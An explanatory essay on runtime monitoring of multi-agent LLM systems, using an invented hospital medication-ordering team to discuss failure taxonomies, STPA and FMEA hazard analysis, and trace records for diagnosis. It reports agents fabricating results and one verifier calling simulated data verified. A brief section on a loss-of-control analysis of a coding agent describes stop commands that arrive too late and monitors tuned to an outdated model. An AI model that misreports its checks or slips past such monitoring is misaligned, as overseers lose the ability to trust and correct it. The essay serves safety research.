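# Runtime monitoring of multi-agent AI systems: detecting faults, diagnosing them and judging whether they are safety-critical

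## How systems of interacting AI agents go wrong

Runtime monitoring of a multi-agent AI system means watching a group of AI agents while they work together on a task, to detect errors, find the part at fault and judge whether the error could hurt anyone. Most such agents now run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as a prompt that fixes its starting state, a running record of its conversation, and an ability to act on its surroundings. An agent acts mainly through tool calls, in which the model writes a structured request, such as a database lookup, ordinary software executes it, and the result is added to the conversation as text. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "harness" for the software around the model, which assembles what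 the model reads, runs its tool calls and tracks the task's progress.

A multi-agent system combines several agents. In some systems, each agent passes its work to the next in sequence. Others have an orchestrator, an agent that splits up the task, gives the pieces to other agents and decides when the job is done. In Magentic-One, an open-source system that appears often in this research, an orchestrator directs a web surfer, a file surfer, a coder and an agent that runs terminal commands. A hand-off occurs whenever one agent passes a task or information to another. Designers accept the added complexity because agents can work in parallel, each with a narrower job and a shorter context to read.

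Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, call the governance of multi-agent systems a pressing challenge because deployed agents increasingly spawn sub-agents. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, asked 53 experts to rate areas from a list of 105 in AI reliability and security. Multi-agent evaluation ranked seventh and multi-agent security eighth, but only six or seven experts rated each, so the exact ranks are unreliable.

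### A medication order

The example used throughout is invented, and any numbers attached to it are illustrative. Four agents prepare a medication order in a hospital. The Reader summarises the patient's record. The Planner proposes a drug and a dose. The Checker compares the proposal with the patient's allergies and known drug interactions. The Orderer submits the order to the pharmacy, and ten minutes later a human pharmacist dispatches it.

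In the central case, the record lists a penicillin allergy, but the Reader leaves it out of the summary. The summary therefore shows a bacterial infection and no allergies, and the Planner proposes amoxicillin, a penicillin. The Checker takes its list of allergies from the same summary, finds no conflict and approves the prescription, which the Orderer then submits.

*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines a failure as the event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error. The cause has to be "adjudged" because somebody must decide where to stop tracing backwards. In the example, the fault could be the Reader's wrong inference that the allergy was unimportant,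 or it could equally be an instruction from the designers to keep every summary under 200 words.

If the wrong inference is the fault, the error is the summary that omits the allergy. The Reader fails when it hands that summary to the Planner, but the system as a whole has not yet failed. Avižienis and colleagues describe this same process, in which the failure of component A reaches component B as an external fault and causes a new error there. Here, the new error is the Planner's proposal. The Checker then approves the proposal, and the whole system fails only when the Orderer submits the order for amoxicillin.

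Many errors never get that far. Redundancy can stop them, as it would here if the Checker went back to the original record. The incorrect state may also not matter. If the Planner had chosen doxycycline, which is not a penicillin, the missing allergy would have changed nothing. An error that is present but has not been signalled is called a latent error.

The term "hazard" comes from safety engineering. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to identifying dangerous system states in advance, defines it as a system state that will lead to a loss under worst-case conditions in the environment. In the example, the hazard is a live penicillin order for a patient who is allergic to penicillin. The loss is the allergic reaction, which happens only if the pharmacist and the nurse both miss the conflict.

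The handbook warns against confusing hazards with failures or with their causes, and the example shows why. An order with the wrong ward's billing code is a failure but endangers no one. If nobody entered the allergy in the record, the hazard arises even though all four agents do exactly what their designers asked.

### Why a team is harder to watch than one agent

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "cascading reliability failures" for what happens when one agent accepts another's erroneous output as valid input. An error that would stay isolated in a single agent spreads between agents in a team, and signs that it may be wrong tend to get lost. For example, the Reader's summary reaches the Planner as plain text that doesn't show which statements the Reader looked up, which it guessed and what it left out.

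*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that settled on a confident probability because no later stage had checked whether the evidence from earlier stages had any substance. In another case from the same experiments, the agents criticised one another's answers, and the pressure to agree wiped out a correct minority view. Adding agents that comment on each other therefore does not automatically add checks. Agents built on the same model are also likely to share blind spots, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists as a separate risk factor. It also reports Barrak's measurements on a team of planner, executor and critic. A flawed initial plan was the strongest predictor of failure, and the later agents corrected only a small fraction of the errors they received.

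A second difficulty is that every later agent can behave well. The Planner's choice of amoxicillin is appropriate for the patient described in the summary, so a monitor that inspects only the Planner's reasoning, tool calls and output format would find no fault. Wang and colleagues found ten runs of this type among 95 failures. In these runs, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted description of the task, so the agents that produced the answer never received the real question.

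Later agents can also hide an early mistake. Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Local Errors to System Failures* that an agent may reject, revise or adopt wrong information, and that quite different combinations of these responses can lead to the same verdict on the final answer. If the Planner happens to pick doxycycline, the order looks fine even though the Reader dropped the patient's allergy, and the Reader may make the same mistake with the next patient.

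Wang and colleagues traced each of their 95 failed runs, from six multi-agent systems, back to the earliest fault whose consequences reached the end of the run. In the 88 runs from the larger of their two collections, the fault typically entered 18% of the way through. Across all 95, the error then passed through a median of five recorded hops before it showed. In 68 runs (72%), something in the trace contradicted the error before the failure. In 41 of those, the contradicting evidence was in an agent's input, but the agent never mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified.

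This is fairly good news for anyone building a monitor, since the evidence was often there to read. The finding deserves less weight, though, because a language model did the annotation and its agreement with human annotators has not yet been measured. As a partial check, 88 of the runs have human labels of the decisive error, and the origin the model identified fell within one step of the label in 59% of them. The model also read each run to the end, knowing that it had failed, whereas a monitor in operation has only the run so far, and most of the runs it watches may be fine.

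### The MAST catalogue of failures

The most detailed catalogue of how multi-agent systems fail is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST), by Cemri and colleagues. Six experts read 150 traces from five open-source frameworks and named the problems they saw, without a preset list of failures, until new traces revealed no new problems. The traces averaged more than 15,000 lines each. In each of three rounds, three annotators then independently labelled five traces, discussed their disagreements and rewrote the definitions. The final taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups, and the team applied it to 1,642 traces from seven frameworks.

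| Group | Share of failures | Modes |
|---|---|---|
| System design issues | 44% | Repeating finished steps 15.7%; not recognising when to stop 12.4%; disobeying the task specification 11.8%; losing conversation history 2.8%; disobeying the assigned role 1.5% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | 32% | Acting against one's own stated reasoning 13.2%; drifting off the task 7.4%; not asking for clarification 6.8%; restarting the conversation 2.2%; ignoring another agent's input 1.9%; withholding information 0.85% |
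| Task verification | 24% | Incorrect verification 9.1%; missing or incomplete verification 8.2%; stopping too early 6.2% |

The shares add up to 100%, so they describe the mix of failures and not the chance that a given run shows one.

Withholding information, the rarest mode in the table, is the one that fits the Reader. In a run that Cemri and colleagues describe, an agent in charge of a phone service knew the required username format but did not pass it on, and the supervising agent did not ask. The logins failed repeatedly, and eventually the task failed. Their example of a verification failure is a chess program that passed its review phases because the code compiled, though nobody had tested it against the rules of chess.

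Human annotators agreed on the labels with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. That figure comes from 15 traces, labelled just after the annotators had spent about ten hours resolving their disagreements. A language model, OpenAI's o1, labelled most of the 1,642 traces. Its kappa against the human experts was 0.77. It found 77% of the failure modes they had marked, and 83% of the labels it gave were correct. The small percentages in the table are therefore uncertain.

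They are also old. The agents ran on GPT-4, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two open coding models, Qwen2.5-Coder and CodeLlama, all released between 2023 and early 2025, and the systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of their tasks. The mix of failures also varies a lot between frameworks, even when the model is the same. On the same programming tasks with GPT-4o, MetaGPT had 60–68% fewer design and misalignment failures than ChatDev, but 1.56 times as many verification failures. The list of failure modes probably still works as a checklist for a system built in late 2026, but the proportions almost certainly don't carry over. The analysis by Wang and colleagues is from November 2026, but its runs come from collections published in 2025, including the MAST traces, so it doesn't provide more current proportions.

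Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone will not fix every failure on the list. Their evidence is that they improved ChatDev without changing its model. Clearer agent roles raised task success by 9.4%, and adding a check against the task's overall goal raised it by 15.6%. Many failures remained after both changes.

A MAST label describes a symptom, which can have different causes. Suppose the Planner's output doesn't account for a patient's allergy. The Reader may have withheld the allergy, the Planner may have ignored it, or the harness may have cut it off when the conversation grew too long. These are three separate modes in the table, but they look identical from the Planner's output. Wang and colleagues assigned "incorrect verification" to 44 of their runs and traced it to five kinds of origin, including 16 wrong decisions, 16 fabrications and 6 corrupted hand-offs. A failure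 can also have more than one cause. Wang and colleagues recorded a second, independent fault in 34 of the 95 runs, and *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per failure for the same reason.

### Faults that no agent committed

Some faults lie outside the agents, in the tools, the network, the harness or the company that serves the model. Suppose the Checker queries a database of drug interactions, the database times out, and the connecting software returns an empty list. The Checker reads the empty list as "no interactions" and gives its approval. Its reasoning is sound, but the approval is worthless because the query failed.

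Wang and colleagues came across a real case of this in Who&When, the best-known test set for identifying which agent caused a failure. It is a public collection of failed runs in which human annotators have named the responsible agent. In 26 of the 58 Magentic-One runs there (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator and the run crashed. In 25 of those, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. The annotators blamed the orchestrator for 4 of the 25 and other agents, mostly the web surfer, for the remaining 21. This finding comes from a plain text search of all the raw traces, so it doesn't depend on the model annotator.

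Even so, outside faults were rarely the first cause. The same authors found that 75 of the 95 runs began with an agent deciding wrongly, inventing something or misreading what it saw, and only 8 with a tool or the environment. But those runs took place in sandboxes, where there is less around the agents to break. Agent faults and outside faults are also sometimes hard to separate. In some runs, an agent passed a tool a placeholder, such as an API key nobody had filled in, and the tool reported success.

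The distinction matters because the faults need different repairs. Retrying may get past a network timeout, but it won't fix a wrong plan. In 56 of the 95 runs, the fault was in the plan, the task description or a stopping rule, and Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to an earlier state would repeat the fault.

### What a monitor has to answer

A monitor for a multi-agent system has to determine whether something is wrong, where it started, and whether it matters for safety. Correctly detecting a fault and locating its origin does not show whether it is safety-critical.

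The same fault can be more severe in one run than in another. If the Reader drops one line from the record, a monitor that compares the summary with the record raises the same alarm whether the line is a knee operation from 2009 or the penicillin allergy of a patient for whom the Planner has proposed amoxicillin. The severity depends on what happens next: which drug the order contains, who will look at it and how many of the ten minutes are left. Avižienis and colleagues therefore grade the severity of failures by their consequences for the environment, and leave the grades to be defined for each application.

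A conspicuous failure may or may not be dangerous, even when the system simply halts. If the Orderer crashes and no order goes out, any monitor will detect the failure and trace it to the Orderer. The missing order is a nuisance if it was for a vitamin supplement, but it can be fatal if it was for an antibiotic to treat a patient with sepsis.

Research on failing agent teams offers little help in judging which failures are dangerous. Cemri and colleagues define a failure as a run that misses its task objective, so a faulty chess program and a dangerous prescription both count. In 92 of the 95 runs that Wang and colleagues examined, no action touched a shared or outside system, so there was almost nothing to harm. Traces of failed runs can help a monitor recognize errors, but people who know a particular hospital have to determine what counts as dangerous there before the agents start.

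## Deciding before operation which states are dangerous

To tell a dangerous omission from a harmless one, a monitor needs facts that are not in the trace. A language model acting as the monitor would have learned in training that penicillin harms some people, but not that this hospital dispatches orders after ten minutes, or whether anyone checks the allergies again before then.

In safety engineering, "hazard analysis" means working out in advance what could do harm. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson has developed since 2004, probably suits a team of agents best, because it analyses safety in terms of who controls what and what information they act on. The analyst identifies the losses and hazards, draws the control structure, looks for unsafe control actions, and then works out how each could occur.

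### Losses and hazards

The analyst first asks what the people with a stake in the system value, then defines a loss for each value. Patients value their health and their privacy, so the medication example has at least two losses: a patient dies or is injured (L-1), and confidential patient data is leaked (L-2).

Hazards come next, and the wording matters. The *STPA Handbook* rules out any mention of a component, so "the Reader omits an allergy" doesn't belong on the list. Neither does the word "unsafe", since the list is supposed to define it. An analyst who ends up with more than about seven to ten hazards has usually gone into too much detail. Three will do here:

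- H-1: A live order specifies a drug or dose that could injure the patient. (L-1)
- H-2: A patient who urgently needs a drug has no live order for it. (L-1)
- H-3: Patient data are open to someone with no right to see them. (L-2)

An order is live from when the Orderer submits it until someone cancels it. H-2 is included because a monitor given only H-1 could do its job perfectly by blocking every order.

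A hazard can be restated as a safety constraint that forbids it. Here, no live order may specify a drug or dose that could injure the patient. A second constraint applies if prevention fails and such an order is live. Someone must then find and stop the order before the pharmacist dispatches it. The monitor therefore has ten minutes, minus the time the pharmacist needs to react.

### The control structure

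In STPA, a controller is anything, human or software, that issues commands to a process and receives feedback from it. Each controller bases its decisions on a process model, which is the information it has about the process. The analyst draws controllers above the things they control, so the diagram shows authority rather than the order of work.

In the medication team, the pharmacy's order queue is at the bottom, and the Orderer acts on it by submitting orders. The Checker is above the Orderer because it must approve each order. The pharmacist can hold, reject or dispatch any order in the queue. The Reader and the Planner command nothing and only supply information, as do the patient record and the drug-interaction database.

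The drawing already shows that the Checker gets all its allergy information from the Reader, and the pharmacist may have no other source either. If the pharmacy screen shows only the drug, the dose and a note that the Checker has approved them, the pharmacist is relying on the same summary as the Checker.

### Unsafe control actions

The analyst then asks when each control action would lead to a hazard. There are four possibilities: the controller doesn't give the command, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or applies it for the wrong length of time.

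| Control action | Not given | Given wrongly | Mistimed or out of order | Wrong duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orderer submits an order | An approved antibiotic for a patient with sepsis never goes out (H-2) | The order is for a penicillin and the patient is allergic (H-1) | The order goes out before the Checker has passed that version (H-1), or an hour after an urgent approval (H-2) | Not applicable |
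| Checker approves an order | A correct, urgent order waits without a verdict (H-2) | The drug conflicts with an allergy or another drug (H-1) | The approval precedes the Planner's last change to the dose (H-1) | Not applicable |
| Pharmacist holds an order | The order conflicts with an allergy (H-1) | The order is correct and the patient needs the drug at once (H-2) | The hold begins after the drug has left the pharmacy (H-1) | The pharmacist lifts the hold with the conflict unresolved (H-1), or keeps it on after the conflict is resolved (H-2) |

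Submitting and approving are instantaneous, so they can't last too long. H-3 needs more rows for actions that move data, such as a web search containing a patient's name.

Every entry describes the patient's true state, not what the agent has in its context. A rule against approving a penicillin when the Checker's information includes an allergy would not apply in the central case, where the patient is allergic but the Checker's information includes no allergies.

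The entries also stay in the table when there is a later safeguard, because STPA is a worst-case method. The pharmacist might well catch the penicillin order, but an analyst who removes the Checker's errors for that reason will soon be tempted to remove the pharmacist's errors because the nurse might catch them.

### Loss scenarios

The last step works backwards from each entry to find what could cause it, for example why the Checker would approve a penicillin for an allergic patient. The *STPA Handbook* suggests four possible causes: the controller may break down, its decision procedure may be flawed, another controller may send it a bad command, or its process model may be wrong.

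In the central case the process model is wrong. The analyst needs to find out why the allergy is missing from it, because the remedy depends on the cause. If the Reader judged the allergy irrelevant, better instructions may help. If the designers' 200-word limit left no room for it, they should change the limit. If nobody entered the allergy in the record, no change to the agents will help. A failed lookup in the interaction database can also lead to a wrong approval. In other scenarios the command is right but has no effect, for instance when the pharmacist presses "hold" and the pharmacy software applies it after dispatch.

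Some of these findings are better addressed by changing the design than by adding a monitor. Giving the Checker its own access to the original record would deal with the dropped allergy directly. If the hospital keeps the current design, the monitor has to make the comparison with the original record.

### Conditions that a monitor can check

*STPA Introduction* (Thomas, 2020) gives a sentence template for each column of the table. The templates say that a controller shall provide a command when some condition holds, shall not provide it when another holds, shall provide it within some number of seconds of an event, or shall stop providing it within some number of seconds of an event. Filling in the blanks produces a requirement, but software often cannot test it.

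*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) takes this further with an agent that resolves calendar clashes. In its example, a user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease, and the agent moves a meeting to make room, then emails the user's colleagues and reveals why. The analysis led to a requirement that emails must not disclose private reasons, which became a rule about data that no email may contain anything marked as private from its recipient. It also led to a requirement that everyone affected must hear of a change promptly, which became a rule about the order of tool calls that one email to each attendee must directly follow every change to an event.

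The same treatment works for the medication orders (the time limit is illustrative):

| Constraint | Condition on the trace |
|---|---|
| The Orderer must not submit an order that the Checker hasn't passed | Each submission has the same fingerprint as an order that the Checker passed earlier in the run |
| The Orderer must submit urgent orders promptly | For orders marked urgent, a submission follows the Checker's pass within five minutes |
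| The Checker must not rely on a failed lookup | Before each pass there is an interaction query for the same drugs, and its status is "success" |
| The pharmacist must not lift a hold while the conflict remains | Before each release there is either a pass for a new version or a signed explanation |
| The Orderer must not submit a drug to which the patient is allergic | Stand-in: no drug in the order belongs to a class listed in the allergy field of the original record |

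The fingerprint in the first row is a hash, a short code that a program computes from the full text of the order. If the Checker passes 500 mg and the Planner then changes the dose to 5,000 mg, the order number stays the same but the hash changes, so the old pass no longer counts. In symbols, for every event submit(h) at time t, the trace must contain an event pass(h) at some time s < t, where h is the hash.

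In the central case that condition holds, because the Checker did pass the order for amoxicillin, but the hazard is still present. Only the last row covers it, and that is the one row a monitor can't check directly.

The constraint is about the patient's actual allergies, but the monitor can only check the drug against the allergy field in the record. It therefore misses an allergy that a doctor mentioned only in a free-text note or that nobody wrote down, and it raises a false alarm over an entry that a later test has disproved. The analyst should list these gaps next to the condition, so that the hospital knows what the pharmacist still has to ask. The calendar rule has a similar weakness, since it protects only information that carries the right label. Doshi and colleagues propose requiring tools to supply such labels, but note that for tools from outside the company, somebody would first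 have to establish whether the labels can be trusted.

Doshi and colleagues tested their rules in Alloy, a program that searches a formal model for every possible sequence of steps up to a set length. Alloy quickly found leaks without the rules but none once they were added, and the modelled agent could still reschedule meetings and notify people. They had not yet built the component that would intercept real tool calls.

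Part of the translation can be automated. In a dissertation, Abdulkhaleq developed an algorithm that turns STPA results into linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Rule-checking software can evaluate these statements.

### Methods that start from broken parts

Two older methods are far more common in industry. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst starts with the components and lists how each could fail, why, and with what effect. *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) then scored each failure from 1 to 5 for severity, probability and detectability, and multiplied the scores to get a risk priority number between 1 and 125. FMEA suits the interaction database well because the database can time out, the effect is an empty list, and an engineer can estimate how often that happens.

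Multiplying the scores for severity, likelihood and detectability can rank a fatal failure below a minor nuisance. Analysts usually give hard-to-detect failures the high score, so a fatal failure that is very rare and easy to detect gets 5 × 1 × 1 = 5, while a minor nuisance can get 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. Sulaman and colleagues reversed the detectability scale, which gave higher priority to failures that existing controls reliably catch. That seems backwards.

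A fault tree starts with one unwanted event and works down through AND and OR gates to its basic causes. It yields the minimal cut sets, the smallest combinations of causes that are enough to produce the event. Suppose the event is "the pharmacist dispatches penicillin to an allergic patient". In one cut set, the Planner ignores the allergy and both the Checker and the pharmacist miss the conflict. In another, the Reader drops the allergy and the pharmacist misses the conflict. The second set doesn't include a Checker failure because, once the Reader has dropped the allergy, the Checker can work correctly and still approve the order.

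This also changes the estimated risk. Suppose the Reader drops an allergy in 1 of 1,000 cases and the Checker overlooks a visible conflict in 1 of 100 (both figures are illustrative). If these failures were independent, a dropped allergy would get past the Checker in 1 of 100,000 cases. But the Checker works from the same summary, so it misses every dropped allergy, and the rate is 1 in 1,000.

FMEA and fault trees tend to miss harm that arises when every part works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* gives the example of the Mars Polar Lander. When its legs unfolded, their sensors produced false signals, as engineers knew they would. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface, although no part had broken. Likewise, a Reader that keeps to 200 words and a Checker that checks the summary both do what their designers specified, even if the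 summary omits an allergy. An FMEA could still find this problem if the analyst thought to list the omission as a failure of the Reader, but the method directs attention to one component at a time.

STPA's developers claim in their handbook that in every comparison it found everything the older methods found, plus more, at a much lower cost. Independent results are less favorable. Sulaman and colleagues applied FMEA and STPA to the same collision-avoidance system for cars. Of 30 distinct hazards, FMEA found 21 and STPA found 22, so each missed eight or nine that the other found. STPA gave a more detailed account of the causes.

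Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, had 21 students analyse train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-avoidance system. Of all the safety requirements anyone found, STPA groups found 44% on average, FMEA groups 33% and fault-tree groups 23%. STPA also took longest, at 116 minutes against 94 and 88. The students were mostly new to all three methods, and the percentages leave out requirements that every group missed. I therefore read this as modest evidence that STPA finds more and fairly good evidence that it isn't quicker for beginners.

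STPA is better for deciding what the monitor should look for in an agent team. FMEA is better for the tools, network connections and databases, which fail in familiar ways and at measurable rates. A fault tree is useful when the hospital already knows which outcome it fears and wants to see whether a single cause could make several safeguards fail. The methods are easy to combine. In the studies covered by *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy*, nine of the eleven teams that used fault trees used them alongside FMEA.

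### Hazard analyses of AI systems

*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (Carlucci, Fillingham et al., 2026) applies STPA to a coding agent used inside an AI company. It sets aside fault trees and FMEA because a gradual loss of control may involve no failed component and no clear starting event. One unsafe control action it identifies is a correct command to stop the agent that comes after the agent has done damage, for example because approval took too long or the warning sat in a queue. A monitor for the medication team could fail in the same way if it identified the right order only in minute eleven.

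They also used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, which examines how ordinary variations in everyday work can combine to cause problems. The analysis suggested that a model upgrade can suddenly leave the monitor tuned to the previous model. It also suggested that a reviewer who reads the agent's explanation together with its code tends to confirm the explanation instead of judging the code. The pharmacist who sees "approved by Checker" is in a similar position. *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* also includes over-reliance on the machine among its loss scenarios.

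Carlucci and colleagues worked from public documents, so they couldn't confirm that any of this happens at a real company, and they declined to rank the hazards for the same reason. They add that other analysts would plausibly have produced a different list. This is a persistent weakness of hazard analysis methods. Potts, Anderson and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods*, note that earlier work in healthcare had found that some of them had low reliability.

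*Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) extended STPA to systems that reconfigure themselves while running. Earlier analyses of such systems had looked for hazards in the part that does the work and ignored the part that makes the changes, which in an agent team would be an orchestrator that adds or replaces agents. Diemert and Weber applied their version to three systems from the literature and concluded that it was workable, though they didn't set out to show that it finds more than other methods.

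All of this takes expert time. In the hospital study *A prospective hazard analysis of real‐time adaptive helical tomotherapy*, four medical physicists led the STPA of a single radiotherapy system, working with a clinical team made up mainly of two more physicists and two radiation therapists. Language models can do some of the repetitive work. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built a tool that creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, action and type of unsafe action. The model has to fill each slot or justify leaving it empty, which prevents accidental omissions. It can still fill a slot badly, and Tetteh and colleagues warn of constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

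### Too many actions to list

Someone has to judge what is dangerous before operation, even though an open-ended agent can do more things than anyone could write down. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (2026) presents the need to list hazards at design time as a drawback of STPA and proposes evaluating policies against the live state of the system instead. But someone still has to write those policies, and deciding what they forbid means judging what is dangerous.

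Hazards are far fewer than actions. The four medication agents can write an unlimited number of messages, but they can harm a patient in only a few ways, and H-1 covers a wrong drug whichever messages led to it. Carlucci and colleagues needed eight hazards for a coding agent that can run commands and change a company's software. Tetteh and colleagues' tool produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, a list that is tedious but possible to review.

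The number of hazards depends on what the analyst counts as a loss. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (Hong, Timperley and Kästner, 2025) used GPT-4o to analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. It counted every kind of disappointment as a loss, including poor personalisation, and found 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Merging similar ones left 50. A hospital that counts only injuries and privacy breaches should get a much shorter list.

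The reply has limits, though. STPA's four types of unsafe control action cover every way a command can go wrong, but the analyst may still have missed some hazards. Hazards are also harder to recognise during operation than to list. For an agent with free use of a computer terminal, "Patient data are open to someone with no right to see them" is a clear enough hazard, but almost any command could cause it, so the monitor would need a great many stand-ins for it. Doshi and colleagues restrict their work to single-task agents because they consider it difficult to state precise safety requirements for general-purpose ones.

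Agents that create other agents are harder still to analyse, because the control structure changes during the run. Diemert and Weber's classification of adaptations helps to show when analysis before operation is enough. If the orchestrator may choose only among team configurations that engineers have shown to be safe under all conditions, the analysis remains valid. If a configuration is safe only under certain conditions, the system has to check those conditions before switching to it. If the orchestrator can invent configurations, they have to be assessed during the run. The hospital can largely avoid this by letting the orchestrator create any number of readers and planners but only one Orderer, which is subject to the conditions in the table.

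## What a system must record to be diagnosable

A monitor can check conditions on a trace only if the system records the data those conditions refer to, such as the hash of each order and the status of each database lookup. Many systems record far less. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Research system, in which a lead agent delegates searches to subagents. Users complained that it missed information that was easy to find, but the engineers couldn't tell whether the agents had written poor queries, picked poor sources or run into tool failures until they added tracing to the live system.

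### The contents of a trace

A trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation, such as a model call, with its start time, duration, status, input and output. It also identifies its parent span, the span for the larger operation it belongs to, so the spans of a run form a tree.

*Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (Seyedghorban, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) presents a tracing tool for agent teams. The tool records each run as a tree of spans, with the whole run at the top, then the phases of the work, the steps of each agent, and finally the model calls, tool calls and messages. A hand-off produces two spans, one for sending and one for receiving, and both include the message's ID and a hash of its text. If the Reader's summary has a "send" span but no "receive" span, it never arrived. If the two hashes differ, the summary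 was altered on the way. The summary's text can't be recovered from the hash, and the spans include only a short preview of it, but the tool can optionally store the full text in separate message records.

To record full traces for *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) placed a program between the agents and the model provider. It copied every request and response and required no changes to the agents. Each step in a trace has the agent's name, its complete input, its output and the logs of any tools it used. Each trace also includes the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's code.

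For the medication team, a usable trace would contain at least the following, with every entry attached to a span (version numbers and times are illustrative):

| Record | Example | What it can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Agent identity | The Planner's name, prompt, tools and model version | Whether errors began with a new prompt or model |
| Actual input | The full text sent to the model when the Planner made its proposal | Whether the Planner saw the allergy |
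| Versions of shared state | Version 12 of the patient record, version 3 of the order | Whether an agent worked from outdated information |
| Check verdicts | The Checker's pass, the order's hash and the allergy list used | What the Checker approved, and on what basis |
| Action receipts | The pharmacy system's confirmation, with the order's hash | Whether an order is live, and which one |
| Timing | Submission at 14:02, dispatch at 14:12 | How long there is left to stop the order |

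The recorded input must be the text sent to the model, after the harness has assembled and truncated it. A copy made before truncation could include, for example, an allergy that the harness then removed.

### Proving that the allergy never reached the Planner

In the central case, the public conversation contains only the four agents' outputs, and none of them mentions an allergy. The conversation would be the same whether the Planner never received the allergy information or the harness copied the allergy field from the patient record into the Planner's prompt and the Planner ignored it. To someone who reads only the conversation, the Planner may therefore seem to have lacked the information even if it had it.

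Conversely, if the summary lists the allergy but the harness cut that line because the context had grown too long, a reader of the conversation will wrongly assume that the Planner received it. Chen and colleagues point out that a sequence of outputs shows the chronological order but not what each component observed.

The decisive record is the Planner's complete input for the call that produced the proposal and for any earlier call whose result that call used. If the allergy doesn't appear in that input, the Planner never received it. The monitor also needs the version of the patient record that was current at the time, to show that there was an allergy to pass on.

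This still doesn't show which agent lost the allergy information. The monitor also needs the Reader's input, because the Reader may have omitted an allergy that was in its input, or it may never have opened the page that lists it. *AppSci-Bench* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a system where an orchestrator delegates programming to a sub-agent that sees only what the orchestrator writes into each call. Some of the finished programs had the wrong field names. The cause was a hand-off loss if the orchestrator knew the right name but left it out of every call, an elicitation gap if the orchestrator had never obtained the name, and an implementation error if the sub-agent had received the name and still got it wrong. All 25 failures over response fields were elicitation gaps, so a better programming sub-agent would not have prevented them.

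Chen and colleagues measured how much the inputs help. They gave a language-model agent 220 failed runs and the correct outcome of each task, then asked it to name the agent responsible for each failure and the decisive step.

| What the trace contained | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No metadata (prompts, tools, system design) | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
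| Neither metadata nor inputs | 54% | 17% |

They also judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of the 184 failures in Who&When, which records only outputs. These tests used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones would probably score higher throughout. But a better model can only make a more plausible guess about an input that nobody recorded.

### Diagnostic contracts

Han (2026), in *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, uses a "diagnostic contract" to set out which records are enough to conclude that a system broke one of its own rules. One part of the contract defines what counts as a violation. The other specifies the evidence: when the contract applies, which facts about the task matter, which records are authoritative, and when those records are complete.

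Han wrote contracts for four kinds of rule. The last column applies them to the medication team.

| Rule | Violation | Authoritative record | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routing | Required information produced upstream is missing from the receiver's input | The receiver's actual input | The Planner's input lacks the allergy |
| Admission of evidence | An agent accepts or weighs evidence against the rules on verification or common origin | The admission decision and the origin of each report | The Checker treats two copies of one note as independent proof that the patient tolerates penicillin |
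| State maintenance | An accepted, relevant item is lost, outdated or overwritten | The shared state before and after the update | A new entry in the record overwrites the allergy |
| Action | The system doesn't carry out a correct decision as a valid action | The submitted action and its receipt | The pharmacy software rejects a correct order for doxycycline because of its format |

The contracts don't cover an agent's own reasoning errors unless those errors also break one of these rules. For example, if the Planner received the allergy information and prescribed amoxicillin anyway, there was no routing violation.

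The verdict depends on all the runs that could have produced the available records. For a given task, let Ω be the set of complete executions, each a full description of one possible run, including events that no log recorded. Let p(w) be 1 if execution w breaks the rule and 0 if it doesn't. The evidence E comprises the records, their origins, the relevant rules and facts, and a statement of what the records cover completely. W(E) is the set of executions in Ω that agree with everything in E. The violation is then

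- **supported** if p(w) = 1 for every w in W(E),
- **ruled out** if p(w) = 0 for every w in W(E),
- **unknown** otherwise.

Suppose the evidence includes the Planner's complete input, and the allergy isn't in it. Every run that fits this evidence breaks the routing rule, so the violation is supported. If the allergy is in the input, the violation is ruled out. If the evidence includes only the public conversation, some runs that fit it break the rule and others don't, so the verdict is unknown. In practice, the software uses a specific check for each contract instead of listing every possible run.

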